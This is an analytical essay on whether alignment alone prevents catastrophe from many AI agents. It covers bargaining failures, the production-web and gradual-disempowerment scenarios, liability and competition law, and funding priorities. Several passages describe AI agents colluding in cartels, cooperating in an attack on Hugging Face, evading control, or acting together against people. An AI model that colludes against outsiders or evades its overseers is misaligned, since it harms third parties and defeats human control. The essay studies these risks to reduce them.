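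This works only if A can check whether B's agents follow the rule. If they only pretend to, A's agents hold back while B's take the stock, and A earns 1. If 90% of rivals don't follow the rule and more than one in nine of those can pretend convincingly, A does better without the rule, even if it is free. Kosoy's incentive therefore depends on methods that let agents inspect one another, which are a central subject of coordination research. Aligned AI might invent such methods, but somebody would need to be confident that they worked.

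The agents must also choose the same solution when several are reasonable. Suppose two companies share a computer with 100 free hours. One could use all 100 hours and the other at most 50. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, each company gets 50 hours. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could get, the first gets about 67 hours and the second 33. If each agent has committed to the solution that favours its own company, they demand 117 hours in total, so they can't agree and the computer goes unused.

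Jesse Clifton, who has written a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, suggested a way for agents to commit early without fixing everything in advance. They could promise to use an established procedure to agree on the facts when they meet, and then apply a rule such as Nash's. But he noted that they would still need compatible ideas of which rules are acceptable. Greater intelligence may not settle this, because there are good arguments for more than one rule and each agent needs to know which one the other will use. One forum commenter proposed that developers choose a rule soon, even at random, and train enough AI systems to use it that later systems will expect it. This might no longer be possible once developers have finalised the training data for the most powerful systems.

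Aligned AI could still help a great deal by making research cheaper. In the example of ten developers, a coordination project cost 12 and earned its funder only 3. If AI reduced the cost below 3, any developer could profitably fund the project alone. Cheaper research wouldn't solve the problem of adoption, though, and obedient systems won't work on coordination unless someone tells them to.

Critch acknowledged that a very well-aligned system might redesign itself to be more transparent and fair if its users needed that, but he preferred to build AI with those features from the start. He thought that giving everyone a more powerful and obedient assistant might only hasten an unhealthy or destructive outcome for society as a whole. Kosoy thought any sufficiently capable AI might automatically be good at coordination, but she did not consider this guaranteed and wanted more research on it.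 She added that if alignment was flawed, it might even be better for AI systems to coordinate badly.

### Would governments act on honest warnings?

Shulman doubted that the production web could get very far if governments had honest AI advisers. In the 2021 thread, he put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion for the world. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. An adviser that didn't blatantly lie would tell their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Only a few powers would have to agree, so Shulman thought they could reach a bargain, and that they would be as strongly motivated as they are to avoid nuclear war.

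He made an exception for a world in which AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) treats a similar world as a likely future. In that future, AI that obeys its owner and can improve itself spreads to more owners until there is a disaster. Whoever controlled the first such system could try to stop the spread, but might lack the nerve, or might start a nuclear war by trying.

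Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might destroy the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger.

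He also doubted that technical research on multi-agent learning would help much, because aligned systems could do that research once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the people who develop AI. People can't leave these earlier problems entirely to aligned AI, because a race between companies could prevent any of them from building it.

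### Obedient systems that start a war

Clifton answered Shulman with a variation on "Flash War", a story in Critch's post. In the original, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically against an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

In Clifton's version, the AI systems mostly do what the leaders want, but the leaders unknowingly take an enormous risk because they wrongly believe that the systems are excellent at military decisions. The systems commit themselves to retaliating at the slightest trigger. They tell the leaders about these commitments and convince them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. When an incident triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the AI still offers their best chance.

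A hypothetical dispute shows how commitments can go wrong. Countries A and B want the same thing, worth 10, and each has an obedient AI system that can either commit to fighting for most of it or stay flexible. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | **B commits** | **B stays flexible** |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | −100, −100 | 8, 2 |
| **A stays flexible** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If A's system estimates only a 1% chance that B's will commit, its expected payoff is about 6.9 from committing and 5.0 from staying flexible, so it commits. If B's system reasons the same way, war is certain. Both systems tried to serve their principals, but each badly underestimated the chance that the other would commit.

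Shulman objected that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should be able to forecast such a risk and warn its leaders.

Better forecasting would make war much rarer in this example but might not prevent it. In one stable outcome, each system commits in one dispute out of 35, because at that rate committing and staying flexible are equally good. Both then commit, and go to war, in one dispute out of 1,225. Over a thousand disputes, the chance of at least one war is about 56%, even though each system judges the other's behaviour perfectly. An enforceable agreement to split every prize equally would avoid the wars.

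Clifton was also less confident than Shulman that leaders would recognise a system that is incompetent at bargaining. They may see it outperform people in many fields and assume it bargains well too, and competition may rush them into using it before they have tested it properly. He argued that if leaders can tell how well an AI system bargains, this may be only because researchers on cooperation have already built the simulated conflicts and inspection tools needed to test it.

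This is a strong objection to leaving all the research to AI, because people need some of the results before they can decide how much to trust the AI. In a later comment, Clifton agreed that capable AI assistants could do much of the thinking about cooperation. But human overseers would have to use the assistants' advice to decide which commitments to make, and he doubted that they would think clearly enough without some groundwork. He also noted that people might lose control of AI early on and no longer be able to delegate the research to it. Work done before then might still make conflicts between AI systems less terrible.

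Some of this groundwork exists. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* covers disputes ranging from lawsuits and algorithmic trading to diplomacy between national AI projects. The centre also studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes in how agents bargain that leave neither side worse off, whatever the result of the negotiation.

### What perfect alignment leaves unsolved

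*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) works out mathematically how much principals can lose through poor alignment and how much through poor cooperation. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Agents and principals have separate payoffs from the same actions, so an agent can do well while its principal does badly.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the Autobahn or a beachfront road. A car alone on its road gets a payoff of 6 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

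| | **Second car takes the Autobahn** | **Second car takes the beachfront** |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, so that both cars are perfectly aligned. Each passenger is better off on the Autobahn whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different routes, the passengers would get 4 on average. Making either car more obedient would not raise the average to 4.

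The passengers could toss a coin for the Autobahn, which would give each of them an average payoff of 4. But the loser would get 2 by keeping the agreement and 3 by breaking it, so the cars also need a way to make binding promises.

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each between 0 and 1. The values for the example below use the scaling from their experiments.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
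|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 for each car |
| **Individual capability** | How much of its possible gain an agent achieves, given what the others do | 1 for each car |
| **Collective alignment** | How closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that wants the best average result | About 0.35 |
| **Collective capability** | How far the agents get from the worst result of pursuing their own interests towards the best available one | 0 |

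Low collective alignment reflects a real conflict of interest. Both passengers want the Autobahn to themselves, so cooperation cannot give them both 6. Collective capability concerns the gap between the 3 they get and the 4 they could average.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the average loss to the principals, compared with the best result available to them:

loss ≤ *M* + *r* × [(*E* − *F*) + (1 − *C*) × (*B* − *E*)] + *R*

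*M* is the agents' total misalignment, with more weight given to principals who have more at stake. *B* is the best average payoff available to the agents. *E* is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice, and *F* is the equivalent figure when the agents make mistakes. *C* is collective capability. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale, and *R* corrects for cases where one factor doesn't fit everyone.

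With perfectly aligned and competent cars, *M* and *R* are zero, *E* and *F* are both 3, and *r* is 1. Since *B* is 4 and *C* is 0, the limit is 1, which equals the passengers' loss. Better alignment can reduce *M* to zero, but removing the remaining loss requires better cooperation.

The loss can be much larger than this. Sourbut and colleagues proved that in some two-player games with two choices each, perfectly aligned and competent agents end up with nearly the worst possible result. They also proved that tiny mistakes can turn the best possible result into nearly the worst. This supports Clifton's worry about systems that are good but not good enough, although the losses are much smaller in many games.

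The theorem is compatible with Kosoy's view because collective capability includes any method of cooperating, including one the agents invent themselves. Sourbut and colleagues even suggest that agents with better cooperative abilities would not face a true prisoner's dilemma. They show that cooperation is a separate requirement from alignment, but they leave open whether people or AI should do the research on cooperation. In their simulations of small random games, aligning agents with their principals mattered more than making the agents more capable, because there was little to coordinate.

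The model counts only principals who have an agent. It leaves out people who live along the beachfront and breathe the exhaust, so outsiders like them could be seriously harmed even when the scores on all four measures are perfect.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent this. The danger resembles Critch's production web, but the argument depends less on shareholders' systems acting against them. People who work for a living could lose their influence even if AI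 systems kept doing what their owners wanted.

Shulman's honest advisers could warn these people too, but the people would have less power than a government to act on the warning. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* argues that AI advisers would not help ordinary people protect their political interests until the models were already good enough to disempower most of those people. Somebody with no expertise and little time would be up against corporate lawyers and government staff who do this full time. Some forum readers also worry that training an AI to be persuasive is easier than training one to help people reason well, so honest advice might lose to skilful manipulation.

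One of the more optimistic readers argued that coordination would be fairly easy once people had solved alignment, and cited *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In it, American and Chinese superintelligences design a system whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Aligned AI might well be able to build such a system. But each country would first have to accept the terms and confirm that the other had installed the same system without a hidden way to override it. If the two countries excluded people without agents from the negotiation, the system would enforce a treaty that ignored them.

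## Can law create a paying demand for coordination?

The law partly determines what companies will pay for. Airlines buy equipment that keeps their planes away from other airlines' planes because the law requires it. If the law required AI agents to treat each other or outsiders in a certain way, every developer would need a method for making its agents comply, and coordination research would have customers.

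### Governance demand

Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social and political pressure on companies to make technology have, or avoid, particular effects on society. He contrasts it with consumer demand. One of his examples is Twitter's decision to keep a civic integrity policy, which he thought was a response to pressure from its staff and the public.

In Critch's account, research comes before the requirement, because lawmakers and professional bodies rarely impose a rule that looks technically impossible. While the necessary algorithms are ten years away, large companies can easily claim that nobody could comply, whether or not they mean to mislead. That claim is much harder to defend once the algorithms exist, and a company that meets the demand early also undermines rivals who call it impossible. Critch thought that preparing solutions in advance was the most important thing a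 computer scientist could do to prevent extinction, provided that researchers didn't exaggerate how complete their solutions were.

The mechanism doesn't fund the first research, which has to happen before there is a rule, and so before anyone needs to buy the result. Public grants can fund that research. Demand created by the rule can then pay for the later and usually more expensive work of turning a method into a product.

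One reader of Critch's post objected that he seemed to treat demands for accountability as good by default. The reader argued that established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers, and that other rules come from people who know little about an activity and want to ban even its legitimate forms. But the reader agreed that giving many more people a say over AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since almost everyone wants to survive.

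Critch replied that he valued Europe's data protection law because it began a process in which governments decide what companies' systems may do with information about people. He valued research on fairness for a similar reason, and because people fight less when they think they are being treated fairly. But he agreed that researchers should work only on legitimate demands. That concession matters for agents because a rule requiring every shopping agent to carry an expensive certificate might keep out fraudsters, but would also benefit Meta and OpenAI.

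### Liability when many agents cause one harm

Courts already make companies pay for harm to people who never bought their products. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the road, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Under Florida law Tesla owed only its share, about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

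That case had two main contributors, but with many, the incentive to prevent harm can disappear even if the victims receive full compensation. Suppose that ten companies' agents together cause $100 million of harm a year, and that each company could remove a tenth of it by spending $5 million. A single company that ran all the agents and had to compensate the victims would spend $50 million to save $100 million. If ten companies split the compensation equally, a company that spends $5 million reduces the total harm by $10 million but its own share by only $1 million, so none of them spends the money.

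A negligence rule can restore the incentive by dividing the cost of the harm among only the companies that failed to take the precaution. Four careless companies would cause $40 million of harm and pay $10 million each, while a single careless company would cause $10 million of harm and pay all of it. Since a careless company always pays $10 million, spending $5 million on the precaution is worthwhile whatever the others do.

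But a court can apply the rule only if it knows what precaution each company should have taken. Coordination research could supply that knowledge. This is Critch's mechanism with judges instead of legislators.

It is also hard for the victim to prove which agents contributed to the harm, because the records belong to several companies, each of which would like to blame the others. Sometimes no company may have been careless. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that even a complete record of their messages may not reveal how they coordinated.

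Courts have several ways to deal with uncertain shares:

| Approach | What each company pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Several liability** | Its own share of the harm | The victim loses out if one company can't pay |
| **Joint and several liability** | Up to the whole harm, after which it can usually seek contributions from the others | A company with a small role may pay far more than its share |
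| **Market-share liability** | A share in proportion to its sales | Works best when the companies sold the same thing |

California's Supreme Court created the third approach in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Judith Sindell blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken, so the court let her claim damages from several large makers in proportion to their sales. Unlike the pills, shopping agents from different companies aren't interchangeable, and one company's agents might cause nearly all the harm.

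*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when careless users and companies that deploy generative AI cause one indivisible harm. The jurors shifted some of the blame from the AI system to its user, which could leave victims without full compensation if the user can't pay. Nevada and Oregon, which normally limit each party's liability to its own share, already make exceptions for some environmental harms. Joint and several liability would help victims, but it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of the ten companies, because they could still divide the damages among themselves afterwards.

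Lawmakers could also decide in advance who should pay for harm. *Governing AI Agents* suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The article warns against tying liability to how closely a company controls its agent, since companies could then escape liability by giving up control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that any party left without liability will invest too little in prevention. It points out that the person who approves an agent's last step is often exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

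On platforms where thousands of agents interact, harm may not be traceable to any one principal's choices. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes examining the platform operator's decision to let agents interact without restrictions, much as a court would examine a developer's decision to leave out a content filter. This is promising because it shifts attention from many contributors to one party that can change the rules for everyone. A marketplace that might have to pay for the harm done by cartels on its site would have less reason to tolerate them for the higher fees they bring.

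The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that existing English contract and tort law will cover most harm from AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the taskforce did not settle what happens when the owners of several agents divide the risk among themselves by contract and their agents then harm someone outside that contract.

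The EU has gone further with new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A victim can claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. This gives developers some reason to test their agents with other companies' agents. However, the rules cover only injury and damage to property or data, so shoppers who overpaid because of a cartel couldn't use them.

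In the heater example, Ben could not sue either, because Ana's agent made a free reservation that the shop allowed and nobody had promised Ben a heater. Liability can make companies prevent accidents between agents, but much of coordination research concerns losses for which nobody can sue.

### How airlines came to buy collision avoidance

In 1986 a small private plane hit an Aeroméxico airliner over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, and 82 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had spent years developing equipment to prevent such collisions, with help from non-profit research laboratories. In 1987 Congress required this equipment on all airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Airlines eventually had until the end of 1993 to install it, and manufacturers competed to sell it to them.

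The equipment, known as TCAS, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to predict whether any will come too close. If one will and it also has TCAS, the two units must select opposite manoeuvres. For example, the first unit to select a climb sends a message that stops the other from selecting one. If both select a climb at the same moment, the plane with the higher identification number switches to a descent.

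That tie-break is arbitrary, and it works because every manufacturer has to build in the same one. In the earlier example of two companies sharing a computer, each agent had a defensible rule for dividing the hours, but the agents failed because their rules differed. A legal standard can solve this kind of problem even if the rule it selects is no better than the alternatives.

For a coordination standard to work, everyone also has to obey it. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both planes, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller who didn't know this told the Russian crew to descend, and they did. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make it much clearer that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller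 contradicts it. A standard for AI agents would similarly have to specify whether a principal can overrule a commitment that other agents are relying on.

TCAS went from public research to a legal requirement to a market, the sequence Critch describes. But it was an unusually easy case. Neither crew wants to crash, so a pilot gains nothing by ignoring the equipment. TCAS even has some value to an airline that installs it alone, because it can detect planes that have only an ordinary transponder. Ana, by contrast, gains if her agent quietly reserves a spare heater. A rule against this would need inspections and penalties, and software that anyone can run at home is much harder to inspect than an airliner.

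### What governments buy and recommend

Governments can also create demand by being large customers. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced the Energy Star label for computers that used less power when idle. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the standard. The government was the world's biggest computer buyer, and manufacturers soon built the feature into most of their machines, including those sold to private customers. People who had bought nothing also benefited from cleaner air.

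An earlier purchasing rule on communication between different makers' computers failed. From 1990, federal agencies had to ask for a family of network protocols called OSI when they bought equipment. Most of the world chose the Internet's protocols instead, partly because they were already working, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A government that wrote an agent protocol into its contracts today could also pick one that most others don't adopt.

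A department that buys AI agents is itself a principal, and will mainly want agents that serve it. To help people like Ben, it would also have to demand agents that show restraint towards outsiders, and accept that those agents might sometimes get less for the department.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the failed network rule, now runs the main American programme on agent standards. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research on identity for "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". Industry is to lead on the standards.

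NIST's early work on agent identity has concentrated on agents inside one organisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on how businesses can identify their agents, limit what they can do and record their actions. The proposal left out external agents from untrusted sources, though a later stage could cover public-facing and personal agents. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* acknowledged that consumer agents are harder. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and may not know it is dealing with an agent if the customer has given the agent a password. Work on credentials that tie an agent to its user was still at an early stage. NIST was still setting out design principles in late October, when it published Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management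 Systems* (2026).

This is useful groundwork, since a shop can't limit each customer to one heater if it can't tell which agents belong to the same person. But identity is the part of the problem that companies were already paying to solve.

American security agencies have addressed harm to outsiders more directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) One practice is to coordinate with affected parties after an incident. The guidance defines an incident as significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's policies or controls, so the term doesn't cover an agent that harms a stranger while doing exactly what its principal asked.

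### What the new AI laws cover

The main AI laws have a similar limit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The risks it covers are that a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The law includes models that "materially contribute" to a disaster, so a developer can't ignore a risk just because its model would be only one cause. But the law has no rules for how agents with different principals should deal with each other. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports from individual developers.

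The EU's AI Act mostly regulates one system or model at a time. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write supporting standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. None was about how agents serving different principals deal with each other.

A code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models comes closer to creating a paying demand. Its list of tendencies that could make a model dangerous includes colluding, failing to coordinate, and coming into conflict with other AI systems. Developers that sign the code therefore have a reason to study these tendencies and may pay someone to devise tests for them. But the code is voluntary, and testing one company's model won't necessarily show how that model behaves among rivals' agents.

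### Competition law as an obstacle

Developers could adopt common rules without waiting for a legislature, but competition law makes this risky. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

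The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several of the companies described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In the earlier example of two companies racing to release a system, a company lost money if only it was careful, but both gained if both were careful. If real companies are in that position, the plaintiffs would allow only the kind of restraint that competition discourages.

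The plaintiff still has to prove there was an agreement. Four executives who support the same idea in public haven't necessarily promised each other anything.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Regulators could publish guidance instead of granting a waiver. That could reassure companies about talks that are probably already legal, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

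Agreements between developers are a separate matter from cooperation between their customers' agents, and competition law treats the various cases very differently.

| Who cooperates | What they do | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Agree to slow down AI development | Risky, because it may restrict what customers can buy |
| **Developers** | Pay jointly for research on bargaining methods | Usually lawful, and a 1984 law limits the damages if they notify the government |
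| **Developers** | Agree that no agent will reserve more than its principal needs | Uncertain: depends on the effect on competition |
| **Two shops' agents** | Agree to charge $95 for a heater | Price fixing, if a court treats the agents' agreement as the shops' own |
| **Two shops' agents** | Arrive at $95 by watching each other's prices | Usually lawful, because there is no agreement |

People who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors, using pricing algorithms to carry out their plan. It is less clear how a court would rule if two AI agents made the agreement without their owners' knowledge. If the agents never exchanged a message, as in the experiment where an agent and a simple program raised their prices to the maximum, there might be no legal case.

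Competition law may therefore discourage developers from agreeing on restraint that would help outsiders, while permitting some unspoken cooperation that harms outsiders. Developers take much less legal risk when they do research together than when they promise each other to use the results. A legal requirement avoids this problem because companies that each obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. They can also generally lobby for such a law together without breaking competition law, even if they all expect to profit from it.

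## If coordination research is underfunded, should the next researcher or dollar go there?

An underfunded field can still be the wrong place for the next researcher, because another underfunded field may study a more important problem. People who want to do the most good therefore compare marginal value, the additional good that one more researcher or dollar would do.

### The marginal-value rule

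The usual rule multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed an early version around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the terms exactly in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the effort, so it falls as current effort grows.

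In an invented example, alignment and coordination are equally tractable, but alignment has an importance of 10 and already gets 100 units of effort, while coordination has an importance of 1 and gets 5 units. One more unit increases alignment effort by 1%, which is worth 10 × 1%, or 0.1. The same unit increases coordination effort by 20%, which is worth 1 × 20%, or 0.2. So the next unit does twice as much good in coordination, even though coordination is a tenth as important. If coordination's importance were below 0.5, the next unit would do more good in alignment.

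Coordination loses its advantage over alignment after five more units of effort. Its total effort is then 10, and another unit is worth 0.1 in either field. This calculation supports moving a few people, which is roughly what Critch advised when he addressed his argument to newcomers.

Dividing by effort assumes that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that this is roughly right for a field with many separate problems. If as many problems need 1 to 10 years of work as need 10 to 100, and researchers start with the easy ones, each tenfold increase in effort solves about the same number. But the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Research on coordination between advanced AI agents is near its beginning, and alignment might depend on one big discovery,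 so dividing by effort could be misleading for both.

Returns can even increase. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that a company with increasing returns can expand and undercut its rivals until its returns start to diminish, but that charities often lack this pressure to expand. A commenter on the essay gave the example of political campaigns, which need a majority to get anything passed. Coordination research may be similar. A common format for agents' offers is useless to a developer that adopts it alone, so spending $1 million on a prototype that goes unused might do no good, while spending $10 million to produce a working standard might do a lot. That favours large joint funds over small separate grants.

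### Which effort counts?

The 100 units of alignment effort in the example include a lot of work that companies do to please their customers. Suppose that only 10 of those units go to hidden failures, which customers can't detect, and that these failures account for 9 of alignment's 10 points of importance. One more unit spent on hidden failures is then worth 0.9, and coordination is no longer the better use of that unit.

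But coordination can be split too. Perhaps four of its five units go to protocols and to security against other people's agents, which companies would pay for anyway. The fifth would then go to restraint among rivals and to protecting people like Ben. If that second group accounts for 0.8 of coordination's single point, adding another unit to it is worth 0.8.

| Work | Importance | Current effort | Value of one more unit |
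|---|---|---|---|
| **All alignment** | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Hidden failures | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Other alignment | 1 | 90 | 0.01 |
| **All coordination** | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Restraint and protecting outsiders | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Protocols and security | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 |

Nobody has measured these quantities, and a small change in them would alter the order. If hidden failures accounted for 7 points instead of 9, restraint and protecting outsiders would come first. The table does show that we can conclude very little from how much companies spend on alignment without knowing what kind of alignment the money buys. The dispute between Critch and Christiano depends partly on this question.

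Critch's ranking also depends less on neglect than his argument about companies suggests. In the 2020 post, he scored each area on how much it would help prevent extinction, as well as on neglect. On the first measure, he gave preference learning and robustness 1 out of 10, computational social choice 7, and accountability and interpretability 8, so he would prefer accountability to preference learning even if both were equally neglected. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got only 2, so he wasn't recommending all research on interacting agents.

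When a reader asked why anyone would put all their hopes in alignment while a second plan was relatively neglected, Christiano replied that he was trying to understand why Critch thought the second plan was so much more important in the first place. The number of researchers working on a plan doesn't show how important it is.

### Why have others left it alone?

A field may be small because other people decided it wasn't worth much. If every funder had the same aims and knew the same facts, they would keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere. In the example, a split of 100 units to 5 would then mean that coordination's importance was 0.5. Someone who puts it at 1 has to believe that the other funders are mistaken or want something different.

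*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* therefore recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the causes do, such as a difference in values. Companies are a good example. If they avoid coordination research because they can't charge for it, their absence doesn't suggest that the research would fail.

The choices of people who share Critch's wish to prevent extinction are harder to explain away. Christiano had considered multi-agent learning and computational social choice, and wrote that neither would be near the top of his list. This is only weak evidence against Critch's scores, since a small community can easily share a blind spot. Critch later explained the neglect by saying that risks from many systems are hard to turn into definite problems. If so, coordination is less crowded partly because it is less tractable, and its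 score under the rule should be lower for that reason.

### Does alignment research bring dangerous systems forward?

Another reason Critch gave alignment a low score was that he thought progress on it mostly gets powerful AI released sooner, which leaves countries less time to agree on treaties about its use.

Critch's view and Christiano's give different results for the same discovery. In an example close to Critch's view, a product's reliability is 4 out of 10 and rises by a point a year, and its developer will release it at 6. A discovery that adds a point today brings the release forward from two years away to one, and the product is no more reliable when it comes out.

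Suppose instead, as Christiano thought, that the developer weighs reliability against speed and releases the product once their scores add up to 10. Reliability stays at 4, while speed starts at 4 and rises by a point a year. Without the discovery, the product comes out in two years with a reliability of 4. The discovery raises reliability to 5, so the product comes out in one year. The discovery still hastens the release, but people get a more reliable product.

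Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o fits Christiano's model better, because the company gave users' approval more weight than its testers' unease. But a company might be stricter with a system that could do much greater damage.

Critch's co-author Krueger describes a related danger, the "ditch of danger", in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to deploy a very badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy. A developer might then earn $1 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, almost all among people who have no share in the profit.

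The ditch was a better reason to hold back alignment research before companies had deployed anything. They now sell agents to millions of people, so more alignment work may mostly help them get out of it. The objection is strongest against the kind of alignment research that companies already fund, such as making models better at obeying ordinary instructions, because it makes a product easier to sell. It is weaker against a test that exposes a hidden fault, since that gives the developer a reason to wait.

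### When better cooperation does harm

Coordination research can also backfire. Critch warned that machines that learn to cooperate may do so without people, and that people could gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster. Sellers' agents that form cartels already cooperate without people on a small scale.

Kosoy points out that badly aligned AI may be safer if it coordinates poorly, so the value of coordination research depends on alignment. Suppose a method that helps agents make deals does 5 units of good if the agents are well aligned, and 20 units of harm if they are not, because they can then act together against people. The method is worth having only if the chance of good alignment is above 80%. Alignment research that raised the chance from 75% to 90% would change the method's expected value from a net harm of 1.25 units to a net benefit of 2.5.

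The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents helped one another, is a real case of cooperation making poor alignment worse.

Funders have taken this danger into account. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, the 2026 joint call will not fund work that mainly makes agents better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. Detecting collusion would be useful however well aligned the agents were, so working on it is a safer choice than improving agents' bargaining skills.

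In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch applied the same caution to every technical field. He argued that judging whether a piece of AI research will help people flourish requires some idea of how others will use it. That makes any single score for "alignment" or "coordination" hard to defend, including the scores he had published himself.

### Shah's judgement in 2021

Shah compared the two fields directly in 2021. He thought Critch's production web required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that the story would no longer be very plausible if people prevented either failure or made it much less severe.

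If disaster requires both alignment and coordination to fail, pessimism about coordination can be a reason to work on alignment. Suppose that alignment fails with a probability of 50% and coordination with a probability of 80%, independently. The chance of disaster is then 40%. Research that cuts the chance of alignment failure by 10 percentage points reduces this to 32%, while research that does the same for coordination reduces it only to 35%. If the two cost the same, alignment research is the better buy because coordination is more likely to fail.

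The calculation doesn't hold if disaster doesn't require both alignment and coordination to fail. Critch thought competition between fairly obedient systems could be enough to cause one, in which case alignment can't make up for poor coordination.

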